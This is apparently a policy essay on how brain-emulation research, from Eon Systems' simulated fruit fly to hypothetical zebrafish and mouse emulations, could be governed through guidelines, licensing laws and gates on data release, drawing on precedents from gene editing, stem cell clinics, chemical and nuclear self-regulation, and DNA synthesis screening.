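Eon's software repeats a loop every 15 milliseconds. When something happens in the virtual world, such as the fly's leg touching sugar or dust collecting on its antennae, the software activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model, and the activity spreads from neuron to neuron. The software then reads a handful of neurons that carry commands out of the brain. One type sets walking speed, two more control steering, and others start grooming or feeding. The virtual body, which has 87 joints and moves in a physics simulator, carries out the commands. This changes what the fly senses in the next loop.

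In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the equivalent of the spinal cord turn commands such as "walk" into leg movements. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that Eon simulates none of these neurons and relies instead on the simulated body's ready-made controllers.

Eon Systems acknowledges many of these limits. The model has no hormones and cannot learn, and its responses do not depend on whether the fly is hungry. Neurons that detect an approaching threat can activate escape neurons in the brain model, but the virtual body does not yet flee. The company calls the fly a research and demonstration platform.

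Michael Andregg, the chief executive of Eon Systems, called the company's simulated fly "a real uploaded animal". In *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), he told The Verge that he and his collaborators think it is "conscious in a limited sense". The scientists The Verge interviewed rejected the claim that the fly was an upload. *Upload the Human*, which appears to be a test version of the company's home page, says the fly has "no hand-coded behaviors", but the company's technical account describes trained controllers and connections that staff set by hand.

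Andregg is probably wrong about the fly, but his remark shows how little a voluntary principle can do. Butlin and Lappas say that an organisation that believes it has accidentally built a conscious system should generally pause. Eon gave no sign of pausing, and nothing obliged it to. People in the field tried to restrain the company's claims. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a private adviser to Eon, had warned it not to announce an upload without very good evidence. The Carboncopies Foundation then publicly criticised the announcement. Andregg conceded that the fly was not a perfect replica but stood by the word "uploaded".

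This dispute was about publicity, and Eon might take advice about a painful experiment more seriously. One of its advisers, Anders Sandberg, raised the welfare problem in 2014 and has thought hard about suffering in emulations. But because he advises Eon, a review committee could not treat him as independent.

### What Eon needed permission for

Eon appears to have needed no outside approval to build its fly. It used published data, and the American Animal Welfare Act covers only warm-blooded animals, according to the definition published by GovInfo.

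The mouse project is different because it needs live mice. In July 2025 Eon Systems advertised for a scientist to run a mouse colony in the San Francisco Bay Area and operate on the animals so that colleagues could record from their brains (*Scientist/Senior Scientist*, 2025). Federal rules protect laboratory mice only where federal money is involved, as Speaking of Research's *When are rats, mice, birds and fish protected by US federal laws?* (2016) explains.

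California closes this gap with a statute. A laboratory, including a private company's, that uses only mice, rats or birds and takes no federal money for animal work must get a certificate from the state and renew it every year. The California Department of Public Health's *California Laboratory Animal Use Approval Program* says applicants should receive one within 30 days. Using animals without approval is a misdemeanour, and the state can suspend or revoke a certificate.

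California's certificate involves much less scrutiny than a British animal licence. The department does not routinely inspect laboratories, although it may do so after a complaint. The law, reproduced in animallaw.info's *Regulation of Use of Animals in Diagnostic Procedures and Medical Research*, requires it to investigate if anyone submits a verified written complaint. An emulation statute could easily include the same duty, and employees would be the most likely to use it. The certificate covers the living mice but not what the company later does to a model of one.

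### He Jiankui and the law that caught him

No emulation company has yet had to decide whether to obey a society's prohibition. The best-known case of someone disobeying one comes from reproductive medicine. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos to protect them from HIV. The ISSCR's 2016 guidelines had called any such attempt premature and said it should be prohibited for the time being. He had a university post but was on unpaid leave by then, and he had also founded companies.

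China already forbade editing embryos for reproduction, but through ministry guidelines, which *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs* describes as harder to enforce directly than legislation. An official investigation, quoted in *Making sense of it all*, found that He Jiankui had put together a secret team in 2016, evaded supervision and forged ethics papers to recruit eight couples. Healthy people took blood tests in place of the volunteers with HIV, whom the rules excluded from fertility treatment.

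Prosecutors charged He with illegal medical practice under Article 336 of the Criminal Law, which covers people who practise medicine without the necessary qualification. A court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2019). Two colleagues received shorter sentences. By then a third edited baby had been born. Similar conduct carries a maximum sentence of ten years in Britain and twenty in France, according to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*. China amended its criminal law from March 2021, according to Xue and Shang (2022) in *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond*. Implanting an edited embryo is now a crime in its own right, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

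The forged papers would have been a problem for a licensing authority too, though an inspector who visited the laboratory might have found the secret project. He also had foreign colleagues who knew of his plans but did not raise a public alarm. Xue and Shang think scientists are potentially the best people to report misuse, but acknowledge that such reporting failed in this case.

A prosecutor would have much less to work with against a reckless emulation company than against the gene-editing scientist He Jiankui. He Jiankui was treating patients, so the law on medical practice applied even though nobody had written it with gene editing in mind. An emulated mouse is neither a patient nor, under present law, an animal. If the company had lied to its investors, the prosecutor might have a case for fraud, but the mouse's treatment would be irrelevant to it.

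### Start-ups and a ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy, and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, a trade body, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing, which makes genetic changes that later generations can inherit. The call therefore had the support of much of the industry as well as its scientists.

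Investors still backed companies that wanted to edit embryos. By November 2025, *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (Palmgren, 2025) had described two new ones, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Preventive had $30 million, and WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* names Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase among its backers. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, told Michigan Public (2025) that people had been "burying our head in the sand" because the subject was controversial. Chase Denecke, who ran a third company, Bootstrap Bio, hoped to speed up the technology and widen people's ideas of what it was for.

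Two of the three companies soon closed. Bootstrap Bio stopped work in late 2025. Manhattan Genomics lasted about four months, and its co-founder Cathy Tie announced the closure in March 2026 (Undark, 2026). The reasons given were money and internal conflict, according to a report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Tie returned investors' capital and told WIRED that she wanted to start another company to do some of the same work. The moratorium call may have made it harder to raise money, but nobody appears to have said so.

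The societies' defenders could fairly reply that laboratory research alone does not breach a moratorium on edited babies, and none of the three companies appears to have started a pregnancy. However, American companies have a stronger reason than the societies' statement to stop at laboratory research. Since the end of 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial involving an embryo with heritable changes, so a company cannot lawfully run one in the United States. The start-ups are therefore evidence that a moratorium without legal force does not stop founders from raising money for the work, but they do not show whether it would stop a company that was ready to start a pregnancy.

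### Clinics that sell unproven treatments

The ISSCR's guidelines say that doctors should not sell unproven stem cell treatments to patients outside proper research. Many companies market stem cell treatments directly to patients, and most of these treatments have no good evidence behind them. Turner and Knoepfler (2016), in *Selling Stem Cells in the USA*, searched the internet for such companies and found 351, with 570 clinics. Turner repeated the search in 2021 and found 1,480 companies with 2,754 clinics, though more thorough searching may explain part of the increase.

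The ISSCR published a handbook in 2008 to warn patients, and in 2010 it opened a website where they could submit the name of a clinic. The society would ask the clinic whether an ethics committee and a regulator oversaw its treatments, and publish the result. Clinics threatened legal action, and the society suspended the service. It still publishes general advice, but a scientific society with a modest budget has little to gain from fighting thousands of businesses in court, even over true statements.

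The FDA has had more success, but slowly. In 2018 it sued two stem cell businesses, one in Florida and one in California, arguing that the cell mixtures they injected were unapproved drugs. It won the Florida case in 2019. It lost the California case in 2022, but won on appeal in 2024. Much of the argument was about whether cells that a doctor takes from a patient, processes and puts back count as a drug. The FDA had the power to stop a company, but it took up to six years to establish that this power covered the company's treatments.

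Clinics have an unusually strong motive to ignore a scientific society, because their income comes from the prohibited activity. A company that sold painful experiments on emulated animals would have the same motive. A company that only wanted to understand how brains store memories would lose much less by giving up a disputed experiment.

### When firms followed rules they could have ignored

Guidelines have sometimes worked much better with companies. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued safety rules for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genes from different organisms. Scientists worried that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease. The rules covered all such research at institutions that received NIH money for it, including privately funded projects, but did not bind companies without federal money.

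Many companies followed the NIH's rules anyway. Eli Lilly, for example, asked the NIH for approval to grow large volumes of bacteria that made human insulin, and in 1980 the NIH added a formal procedure for voluntary compliance that protected companies' trade secrets. Companies complied partly because their own staff would have been the first to fall ill after an accident. Members of Congress had also introduced several bills to regulate the work, and although none passed, a scandal might have revived them.

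Some places bound companies by law instead of relying on goodwill. When Harvard planned a new recombinant DNA laboratory in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments and asked a board of local residents to study the matter. The board recommended that the work go ahead under the NIH rules with some additions. In February 1977 the city adopted this as an ordinance, which covered private laboratories as well as universities. This clear local law evidently did not drive the industry away. Cambridge is now one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, although Harvard and MIT would have made it attractive to companies under most rules.

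The Cambridge ordinance is the best precedent for combining expert rules with legal enforcement. Experts wrote the technical rules and could revise them, and a legislature required everyone in its territory to follow them. San Francisco could in principle do the same for brain emulation if a scientific society wrote suitable rules.

Emulation companies would have weaker reasons than Eli Lilly to comply voluntarily. Mistreating an emulation doesn't expose staff to infection, and no legislature is close to passing a law on emulation that companies might hope to prevent by behaving well.

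### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Studies that compare many companies deserve more weight than individual cases, which are easy to choose selectively. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry set up a programme called Responsible Care. From 1989, members of the main trade association had to commit to codes on pollution, safety and relations with local communities. For years no outsider checked whether companies complied, and the association did not expel those that fell short.

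King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of a self-regulation programme with non-members, using government records of toxic emissions from several thousand plants between 1987 and 1996. After adjusting for each plant's size and type of work, they found that members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. They suggest that a programme without penalties attracts companies that want to hide poor performance and lets existing members make less effort.

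In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16%. But in a companion paper, they found that membership reduced accidents at plants by roughly two-thirds.

A likely explanation is that an accident destroys the company's own equipment and injures its staff, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, companies follow voluntary rules that protect themselves and neglect those that protect others. Rules about suffering in emulations would protect only the emulation, so the pollution result is more relevant. The comparison is not exact, because chemical companies had to spend money to cut emissions, while an emulation company could sometimes comply by not running an experiment.

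Nuclear power is the usual example of self-regulation that works. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams inspect and grade every plant, and its president presents the grades to the chief executives together, so each knows how the others are doing. Insurers also consider the grades when setting premiums.

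Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO depended on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government body that could close a plant. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the management for years with little effect, until the commission shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the utility, whose leaders soon left.

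Utilities also feared that one more accident would turn the public against all of them. Emulation companies might come to share this fear, and Carboncopies has already warned that one company's exaggerations could discredit the whole field. However, INPO keeps its plant grades confidential, which may encourage candour but would do little to persuade an animal charity that someone was looking after emulated mice.

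### Commercial clinics under a licence

In British fertility treatment, the statute came before the companies. The HFEA expects the same standards from every clinic, whoever pays for the treatment, and no clinic can leave the scheme and carry on creating embryos. So even without the power to fine, the HFEA can count on companies to admit its inspectors, which the ISSCR could not do with stem cell clinics.

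Some fertility companies operate outside the licensing scheme. A briefing for the House of Lords from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) describes online businesses that advertise treatment, advise patients and manage their care, sending them to a licensed clinic only for steps that legally require one, such as egg collection. These businesses do not need a licence because the law licenses physical premises. Some list an "HFEA regulatory fee" among their prices, which gives patients the impression that the authority regulates them. One of the best known, Apricity, closed suddenly in December 2024. The HFEA has asked Parliament to bring such services into the scheme.

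An emulation business could be split among several companies. One might hold the model, a second rent out the computers, and a third sell access to customers, who would choose what to do to the emulated animal. A statute that licensed only the laboratory would miss most of this activity. A better statute would make one company legally responsible for every run of the emulation, whoever ordered it. The obvious choice is the company that controls the working copy.

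### Would the new AI laws apply?

Recent California and New York laws on advanced AI might already cover an emulation company. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold.

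A small emulation company would fall far below both thresholds. If a computer updates each of a mouse emulation's 10¹¹ connections a thousand times per simulated second, it performs 10¹⁴ operations per simulated second, so reaching 10²⁶ would take about 30,000 simulated years. These operations would also come from running a model, whereas the California threshold counts training. Eon's fly model needed almost no training, since its makers tuned a single constant.

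Lowering the thresholds would not help much, because the California law is about catastrophes, which it defines by deaths, injuries and financial damage to people. A company could hurt a million emulated mice without causing a catastrophe in this sense. A very large AI company that began to emulate animals would already have to publish a safety framework for its frontier models, but the framework would not have to mention the animals. A legislature could use these laws as a template for reporting and whistleblowing, but it would have to write a new rule for when they apply, based on the kind of brain that a model copies.

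### One company, two gates

A hypothetical London start-up has twenty staff and enough venture capital for eighteen months. It records from living zebrafish larvae, maps one larva's brain and keeps the map secret. It then builds an emulation, intending to give thousands of copies a simulated injury and see which compounds calm them. Drug companies will pay for the results.

The recordings need a Home Office licence because the fish larvae are more than five days old. The licence covers only work on the living fish, and the company does not have to tell anyone outside it that the emulation exists.

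Suppose first that a neuroscience society has adopted the illustrative categories for emulation. The first run would need specialised review, and a committee would probably refuse the mass testing for now, just as the categories rule it out for mice. The start-up has no ethics committee, so it would have to find one. It might well pay a commercial board, which has some incentive to keep its customers. If that board refused, the founders could try another or go ahead without approval.

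A scientific society's best chance of binding start-ups is through the drug companies that would buy their results. Drug companies have reputations to protect and already audit the laboratories that run animal tests for them, so they could agree to buy only results from research that a recognised committee had approved. A start-up that depended on these buyers could not sell its results without review. If the large buyers kept to the agreement, it would work as well as a funder's condition does in a university. It would not work for a business that sold to individuals. The test version of Eon's home page offers a first generation of human uploads at $7 million each, and a dying customer might not ask whether a committee had approved the research on mice.

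Now suppose Parliament has passed the illustrative licensing law. The founders risk prison if they start the first run without a licence. The authority can insist on seeing the secret map, which a society cannot. It might allow a hundred copies rather than thousands, cap their total simulated time and have an inspector read the record of every run. If it refused a licence, the company could appeal, and its investors would at least know the reason.

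The law would burden an honest company more than guidelines would. A wait as long as Kathy Niakan's, four to five months, would use up about a quarter of the start-up's money. Competitors might also learn its plans from published minutes, though an authority could withhold commercial details, as the NIH did for companies that volunteered. A dishonest company would be at greater risk of being reported by its staff, because British law protects employees who report a crime or a breach of a legal obligation, and running an emulation without a licence would be both. Breaching a society's guidelines would normally be neither, so an engineer who reported it could lose their job and have no claim.

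Either system would struggle if the founders moved the company abroad. The company might also run out of money, as young companies often do, and the emulation would then be one of the few valuable assets left for a liquidator to sell. Under the illustrative law, the liquidator would need a licence to pass on a working copy, and the buyer would probably need one too. Under guidelines, the liquidator could sell it to the highest bidder.

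## Can open-source work be gated at all?

Whoever buys the emulation from the liquidator could also post it online for free. No company would then be responsible for it, and anyone with a suitable computer could run it. Volunteers already work with fly models this way.

### What anyone can download

FlyWire, the project that mapped a female fruit fly's brain, has put 139,255 proofread neurons and more than 50 million synapses online for people to browse. Philip Shiu's 2024 model uses an earlier version of that map, and the model's code is public too.

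The code is less valuable than the wiring map. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) uses only three short equations and about ten constants, so a competent programmer could rewrite the model from the paper. The model works because of the map. With the real wiring, a simulated taste of sugar set off the main feeding neuron in every run. When the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, the neuron fired in one run out of 100.

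The other parts are also free. Eon's fly uses a published body model called NeuroMechFly, and Janelia helped make another, flybody. The physics engine that moves them both costs nothing. OpenWorm packages its roundworm so that a newcomer can run it with a few commands.

A map of the male fly's central nervous system set off the September 2026 craze. *Cell* published the map's primary paper, Berg, Beckett and colleagues' *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026), on 3 September. But the first version of the map had been public since 5 October 2025, according to HHMI Janelia's *Release notes* (2026), so a journal that wanted to put conditions on its release would have been eleven months too late.

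According to HHMI Janelia's *Download the dataset*, a single 1.1-gigabyte file, smaller than many films, holds every connection in the male fly. The microscope images behind it would fill about a million gigabytes uncompressed. The data carry a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt them for any purpose if they credit the makers. The makers cannot withdraw that permission later.

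Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that software engineers had connected the map to the games Doom and Super Mario 64 by the Monday after the paper came out. *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (Webb, 2026) found hundreds of demonstrations by the end of the month. The data had been online for most of a year, so publicity probably did more than access to prompt these projects.

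### A gaming computer is enough for a fly

*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) documents one home set-up, nine days after the *Cell* paper. Its builder runs all 166,700 neurons of the male map on a Windows PC. A webcam serves as the eyes. The motor neurons light up a panel of 256 LEDs and drive the legs of a small walking machine, whose motion sensors feed back into the fly's sense of balance.

Günaydın, in *A real fly brain · in your browser · no install*, goes further and puts a fly's brain, nerve cord and body on a web page. The page downloads about 300 megabytes, and the visitor's device does the computing. The brain comes from a female fly and the nerve cord from a male, so Günaydın joined them by matching neuron names.

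| Set-up | Neurons | Speed compared with a living fly |
|---|---|---|
| Shiu and colleagues, one processor thread | 127,400 | about 300 times slower |
| Günaydın, laptop web browser | 139,255 (brain only) | about 4 times slower |
| *Fly Rig Anatomy*, home PC's processor | 166,700 | about 4 times slower |
| *Fly Rig Anatomy*, same PC's graphics card | 166,700 | about 1.5 times faster |

The graphics card in the last row is a gaming model from 2021. People can also use less suitable equipment if they are willing to wait. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, written by an amateur, reports a wait of at least ten minutes for a laptop to render five seconds of simulation.

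These models are still too crude for protecting the simulated fly to justify requiring a licence. The builder of the home rig found that signals from the simulated eye die out before they reach the central brain, because the fly's early visual neurons do not fire spikes and the model simulates every neuron as if it does. Another group of about 410 neurons switches on after almost any stimulus and never switches off.

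A zebrafish larva has about 100,000 neurons, fewer than a fly. If a fish model treated its neurons as simply as the fly models do, it would probably run on the same gaming card. The first vertebrate emulation may therefore not need a computer that anyone could ration, unless a faithful one requires much more detail in each neuron.

A mouse model would need far more memory than a home graphics card has, but cloud companies rent out servers with eight high-end chips, and the largest of these could just hold it. A volunteer who did not mind waiting could use a server with ordinary memory instead. Running the model slowly would not protect the simulated mouse, because a simulated second contains the same events however long it takes to compute.

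### Nobody to refuse

A society's guidelines work through employers, funders and journals, and a hobbyist may need none of them. Mineault reports that in the fly's first two weeks of fame, people turned it into a cryptocurrency trader, launched joke currencies in its name and showed it a feed called Flytok. These people seem unlikely to ask a neuroscience society for advice.

Some hobbyists have scruples. Webb thinks the simulated fly is unlikely to be sentient and would not want the experiments to stop, but admits to "a nagging feeling of wrongness" about them. A society could write useful guidance for people who feel this way, as amateur biologists have already tried to do.

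By 2011 several hundred people were doing biology experiments in garages and shared workshops, and outsiders worried about accidents and weapons. That year DIYbio.org, a network for these amateurs, held meetings in London and San Francisco that produced a European and a North American code of ethics. Each is a short list of principles, such as openness, safety and peaceful purposes. Neither has a committee or a register, and neither gives anyone the power to refuse an experiment.

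The codes probably had most effect in shared laboratories, which can exclude members who break them. This covered most amateurs, since a 2013 Wilson Center survey found that only about 8% worked solely at home. The codes did not stop Josiah Zayner, a former NASA scientist who sold gene-editing kits, from injecting himself with a gene-editing mixture in front of an audience in 2017. The US Food and Drug Administration then warned that selling such kits for people to use on themselves was illegal.

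Emulation doesn't require a shared lab, since a hobbyist with a gaming computer has everything needed at home. Codes like those in biology, which could not reach a minority of practitioners, would therefore fail to reach nearly everyone working on emulation.

One of the fly demonstrations suggests that hobbyists pay attention to rules that someone enforces. Fly64, which connects the male fly connectome to Super Mario 64, makes users supply their own copy of the game. Webb notes the irony that Nintendo has more rights over Mario than the fly has over its connectome. Copyright law influenced this project because Nintendo is known to pursue people who distribute its games, and the website hosting the code would remove a copy of the game on request.

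### A licence needs an address

The HFEA licenses premises and makes one named person responsible for what happens there, but an open-source project may have neither premises nor a responsible person. Forty people in a dozen countries might contribute to it, some under false names, without any of them ever running the finished model.

Günaydın's web page runs the fly on the visitor's own phone or laptop. It also produces replay links. Opening one makes the device repeat the whole simulation, with the same keystrokes fed to the same neurons. If the model were a fish that could suffer, sharing a link to a painful run would make the suffering happen again on every device that opened it. Under the illustrative licensing law, each visitor would be running an unlicensed emulation, and inspectors would not have the record of runs they rely on.

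The HFEA has encountered a mild form of this problem with the online fertility services that its licences do not cover. In its June 2026 briefing, it explains that some exist only as "a collection of different online parts, brought together under a single brand". Some publish their own success rates, as a licensed clinic would. Agreements with licensed clinics cover the quality of some services but not others.

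The broader legal definition of fertility services that the HFEA wants would work against businesses with published prices and customers who complain, but would do much less against volunteers who sell nothing. Even with online services, the HFEA keeps control over work that has to be done physically, such as egg collection. Emulation also has a physical step, but it comes at the beginning, when a laboratory scans the brain.

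German law on genetic engineering also regulates laboratories, and officials have applied it to amateurs. When home gene-editing kits became popular, the federal consumer protection office warned in 2017 that using them outside a licensed laboratory could bring a fine of up to €50,000. The threat was credible partly because the kits arrived by post, which made them much easier to notice than a 1.1-gigabyte download.

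### Is the code protected speech?

American websites host much open-source work, so American law on publishing code matters even to a British statute. The leading cases are about encryption. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export strong encryption software and counted posting it online as export.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled in his favour. The judges reasoned that source code is a form of expression because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. They objected to a licensing system that gave officials almost unlimited discretion to refuse and gave applicants no proper route to a court. The full court then decided to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's opinion, and the government relaxed its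 rules before the rehearing. The opinion remains influential but is not binding on any court.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had wanted to post encryption programs for a course. The court also held that because code makes computers do things, the government may regulate it if the rule serves a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The decision binds courts in four states. A year later, another appeals court used similar reasoning to uphold an order that stopped a hackers' magazine from posting a program for copying DVDs.

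On this reasoning, a law against running an emulation without a licence would probably survive, because it punishes an act. The ban on passing on a working copy is more vulnerable to challenge. Its defenders would have to persuade a judge that preventing suffering is a substantial interest even though experts disagree about whether emulations suffer. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a related law, a federal ban on selling depictions of animal cruelty, because its wording covered far too much, although cruelty itself remained a crime.

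*Bernstein* also suggests how to write a better ban. A licensing system with fixed deadlines, written reasons and an appeal to a judge, like the HFEA's, would avoid the faults the panel found in the encryption rules. Britain has no First Amendment, so Parliament would have more freedom, but a British authority could not make an American website take the file down.

### What the EU AI Act leaves out

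The European Union's AI Act regulates some publicly released software, but its exemptions would cover nearly all emulation work. The Act does not apply to AI systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, or to research, testing or development before a product reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as users. Systems released under free and open-source licences are also exempt unless they fall into the Act's categories for prohibited, high-risk or certain other uses, such as chatbots whose users must be told they are dealing with AI.

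None of those categories concerns harm to the system. The Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so it would not protect an emulated fish even without the exemptions. It is also unclear whether a brain model with fixed wiring counts as an "AI system".

The AI Act's exemptions for research and open-source work matter more as an example of what legislators tend to exempt. They make sense in a law about products, because a program still in the laboratory cannot hurt a customer. In emulation research, however, the possible victim is the emulated mind, and the harm would happen in the laboratory. An emulation statute with the same exemptions would cover hardly anyone.

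### Control where the data begin

If nobody can supervise the people who run emulations, a gate could apply earlier, when a brain is scanned. Imaging a mouse's brain would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect the images of even a small mammal's brain to reach the exabyte scale, or about a billion gigabytes. Only a few institutions could attempt this, and their addresses, employees and funders would make them easier to supervise than volunteers.

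It is better to require permission for releasing a brain map than for scanning the brain. A map cannot suffer, and it has many uses besides emulation, such as comparing healthy and diseased circuits. A gate on scanning would block all of these uses to prevent one.

A gate at release would have to protect the model, which at one to two terabytes fits on a portable hard drive. The images are too large for a volunteer to copy. For the fly, HHMI Janelia requires researchers to create an account to query the map through its neuPrint service, while the file with every connection is available for bulk download. A host could similarly divide access to mouse data, keeping browsing open to everyone and giving the complete file only to applicants who explain what they will do with it. It would also have to limit how much one account could query, or a user could rebuild the file piece by piece.

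Human genetics already restricts access to some data. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has kept individual patients' data in a controlled database since 2007. A researcher applies, an official at the researcher's institution signs the application, and a committee decides. The field has continued to grow under this system. But volunteers without an institution cannot get access, so a similar system for emulation research would exclude open-source communities rather than regulate them. A scientific society could instead review volunteers' applications itself.

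Either system could run this gate. Funders and hosts could adopt a society's categories and refuse the file to anyone without a committee's approval. A statute could make it an offence to release a complete vertebrate map without permission, and the laboratory responsible would be identifiable. But both would depend on agreement between countries, because a single unrestricted release anywhere would defeat them.

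### Lessons from DNA suppliers

Companies that make DNA to order have run a gate of this kind since 2009, because a customer could order the genes of a dangerous virus. That year, five large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and to check who the customer was. The US government issued similar guidance in 2010. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened, but in 2025 President Trump ordered officials to rewrite that rule.

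The voluntary agreement came first, and the government later used funding to give it some force. The gate worked on customers who belonged to no institution, because anyone without a synthesis machine had to order from a supplier.

Suppliers' screening of DNA orders could also be evaded. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered split and disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. An emulation team could similarly obtain a brain's regions separately, or ask for a map without its pain circuits and restore them from another source.

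Data hosts have a harder time controlling access than DNA suppliers do. A supplier has to make the molecule again for each customer, so it gets another chance to refuse, but a host that approves one careless applicant may permanently lose control of the map.

Code repositories could at least make copies of an emulation harder to find. In 2019 the maker of DeepNude, a program that produced fake nude pictures of women, withdrew it within days after it became known. Copies soon appeared on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, which removed those it found under its own rules, without any new law. The program remained available, but casual users had to look harder for it. A repository could do the same for working vertebrate emulations if a scientific society told it what to look for.

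Large computing providers would be a weaker check. They can see how much memory a customer uses and who pays the bill, but normally not whether a program is emulating a mouse or forecasting the weather. They could ask customers to declare vertebrate emulations and give an approval number. This would stop honest customers who lack approval and create evidence against dishonest ones, because a false declaration is easier to prove than a simulated injury. It would not affect someone emulating a fish on a home computer.

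### What closing the data would cost

The usual objection to gating is that released data cannot be recalled, and for the fly this is plainly right. Nobody could collect every copy of the 1.1-gigabyte file, and the licence gives them no legal ground to try. Even some human data have been released. The scans of a small sample of human cortex known as H01 are available to anyone under a similar licence, according to *Released datasets and visualizations in Neuroglancer*.

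The objection is weaker for animals whose brains nobody has fully mapped, such as the mouse, because there is no complete map to recall. The zebrafish is an intermediate case. Januszewski and Jain report that their team has already released an open preliminary dataset combining the activity and structure of one larval fish's brain, and that a fully proofread map is coming. Unless the team changes its plans, the first full brain map of a vertebrate protected by British animal law will probably be available for download before any gate exists.

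Another objection, with good evidence behind it, is that closing data harms science. Shiu's team could not have built their model without a public map, and 91% of the 164 predictions they could test agreed with experiments. Google's partners released the male map with three companion papers on vision, taste and social behaviour. The amateur who built the home rig worked out why the visual signals in other people's fly games kept dying, and published the explanation. Open data also let outsiders check a company's boasts, which the field needed when Eon announced its "upload". Public funders mostly favour sharing too. Since 2023 the NIH has required the researchers it funds to plan how they will share their data.

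José Muñoz, a researcher affiliated with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, offers a way to avoid the choice in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026). Muñoz is writing about recordings from people, and argues that laws should regulate what someone does with brain data, because this protects the people concerned without freezing basic research. In principle this is right for emulation too, since mapping a brain is harmless and burning an emulated paw may not be. In practice, a regulator can watch what a company does with customers' brain recordings much more easily than what a stranger does with a file at home, so controlling the source is a cruder rule but one that a regulator could enforce.

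Requiring permission would also burden some people more than others. A university group would lose a few weeks to an application, while a curious teenager would probably give up. That might be acceptable for a complete mouse map, which few teenagers could use anyway, but it wouldn't be worthwhile for flies and worms, where the chance of suffering is smaller and volunteers have contributed most.

### One volunteer project, two gates

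Suppose forty volunteers meet in an online chat group and decide to put a simulated zebrafish larva on a web page, as Günaydın did with the fly. They take the public map and recordings, adapt Shiu's equations and add a body. The organisers are a schoolteacher in Manchester and a programmer who uses a pseudonym and has never said where they live. Visitors will press keys to make the fish swim, turn and flee, and one volunteer suggests adding a key that activates its injury-detecting neurons.

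Suppose a society has adopted the illustrative categories. Under these categories, the first run of a fish model that meets the minimum standard needs specialised review, and so does the injury key. The teacher knows about the guidelines and wants to follow them, but has no university committee to ask. If the society runs a free panel for volunteers, the teacher can apply to it. The panel might allow ten simulated minutes on the teacher's own computer, with the injury neurons disconnected, and ask to see the results before the page opens to the public.

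The programmer disagrees, copies the code and adds the key in an afternoon. The society can publish its objections and ask the website that hosts the page to remove it. The site will do so only if it has agreed to follow the society's categories, and even then the page reappears on a less strict site, with fewer visitors.

Suppose Parliament has passed the illustrative licensing law. The teacher would commit a crime by running the fish without a licence, and would have to list every computer it runs on. No authority could license a page that runs on visitors' phones. An authority might license a design in which the fish runs on one computer in Manchester, visitors send it commands over the internet, and that computer records everything. That would be an improvement, since one fish would replace thousands of copies. But it would cost money that the volunteers may not have, and the teacher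 would have to accept personal liability for a hobby. Many people in that position would leave the project.

The programmer would be no easier to find than before. British visitors to the pirate page would be breaking the law, but no prosecutor would charge thousands of people for opening a link. The authority could ask a court to make British internet providers block the page, as copyright owners already do with pirate film sites, but this would only stop people who do not know how to get round the block.

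Both systems would have controlled the teacher, who was willing to comply, but neither would have stopped the programmer. The licence would have had somewhat more effect, because blocking and the threat of prosecution would have kept most of the British public away from the page.

To emulate a mouse, the same volunteers would need the complete map and would probably have to rent a large server. The programmer would have to apply to the host for the map file, and a host that required approval from a society's panel or a licensing authority would ask for a real name. This works only if the laboratory that makes the map agrees to the conditions before it publishes the first version.
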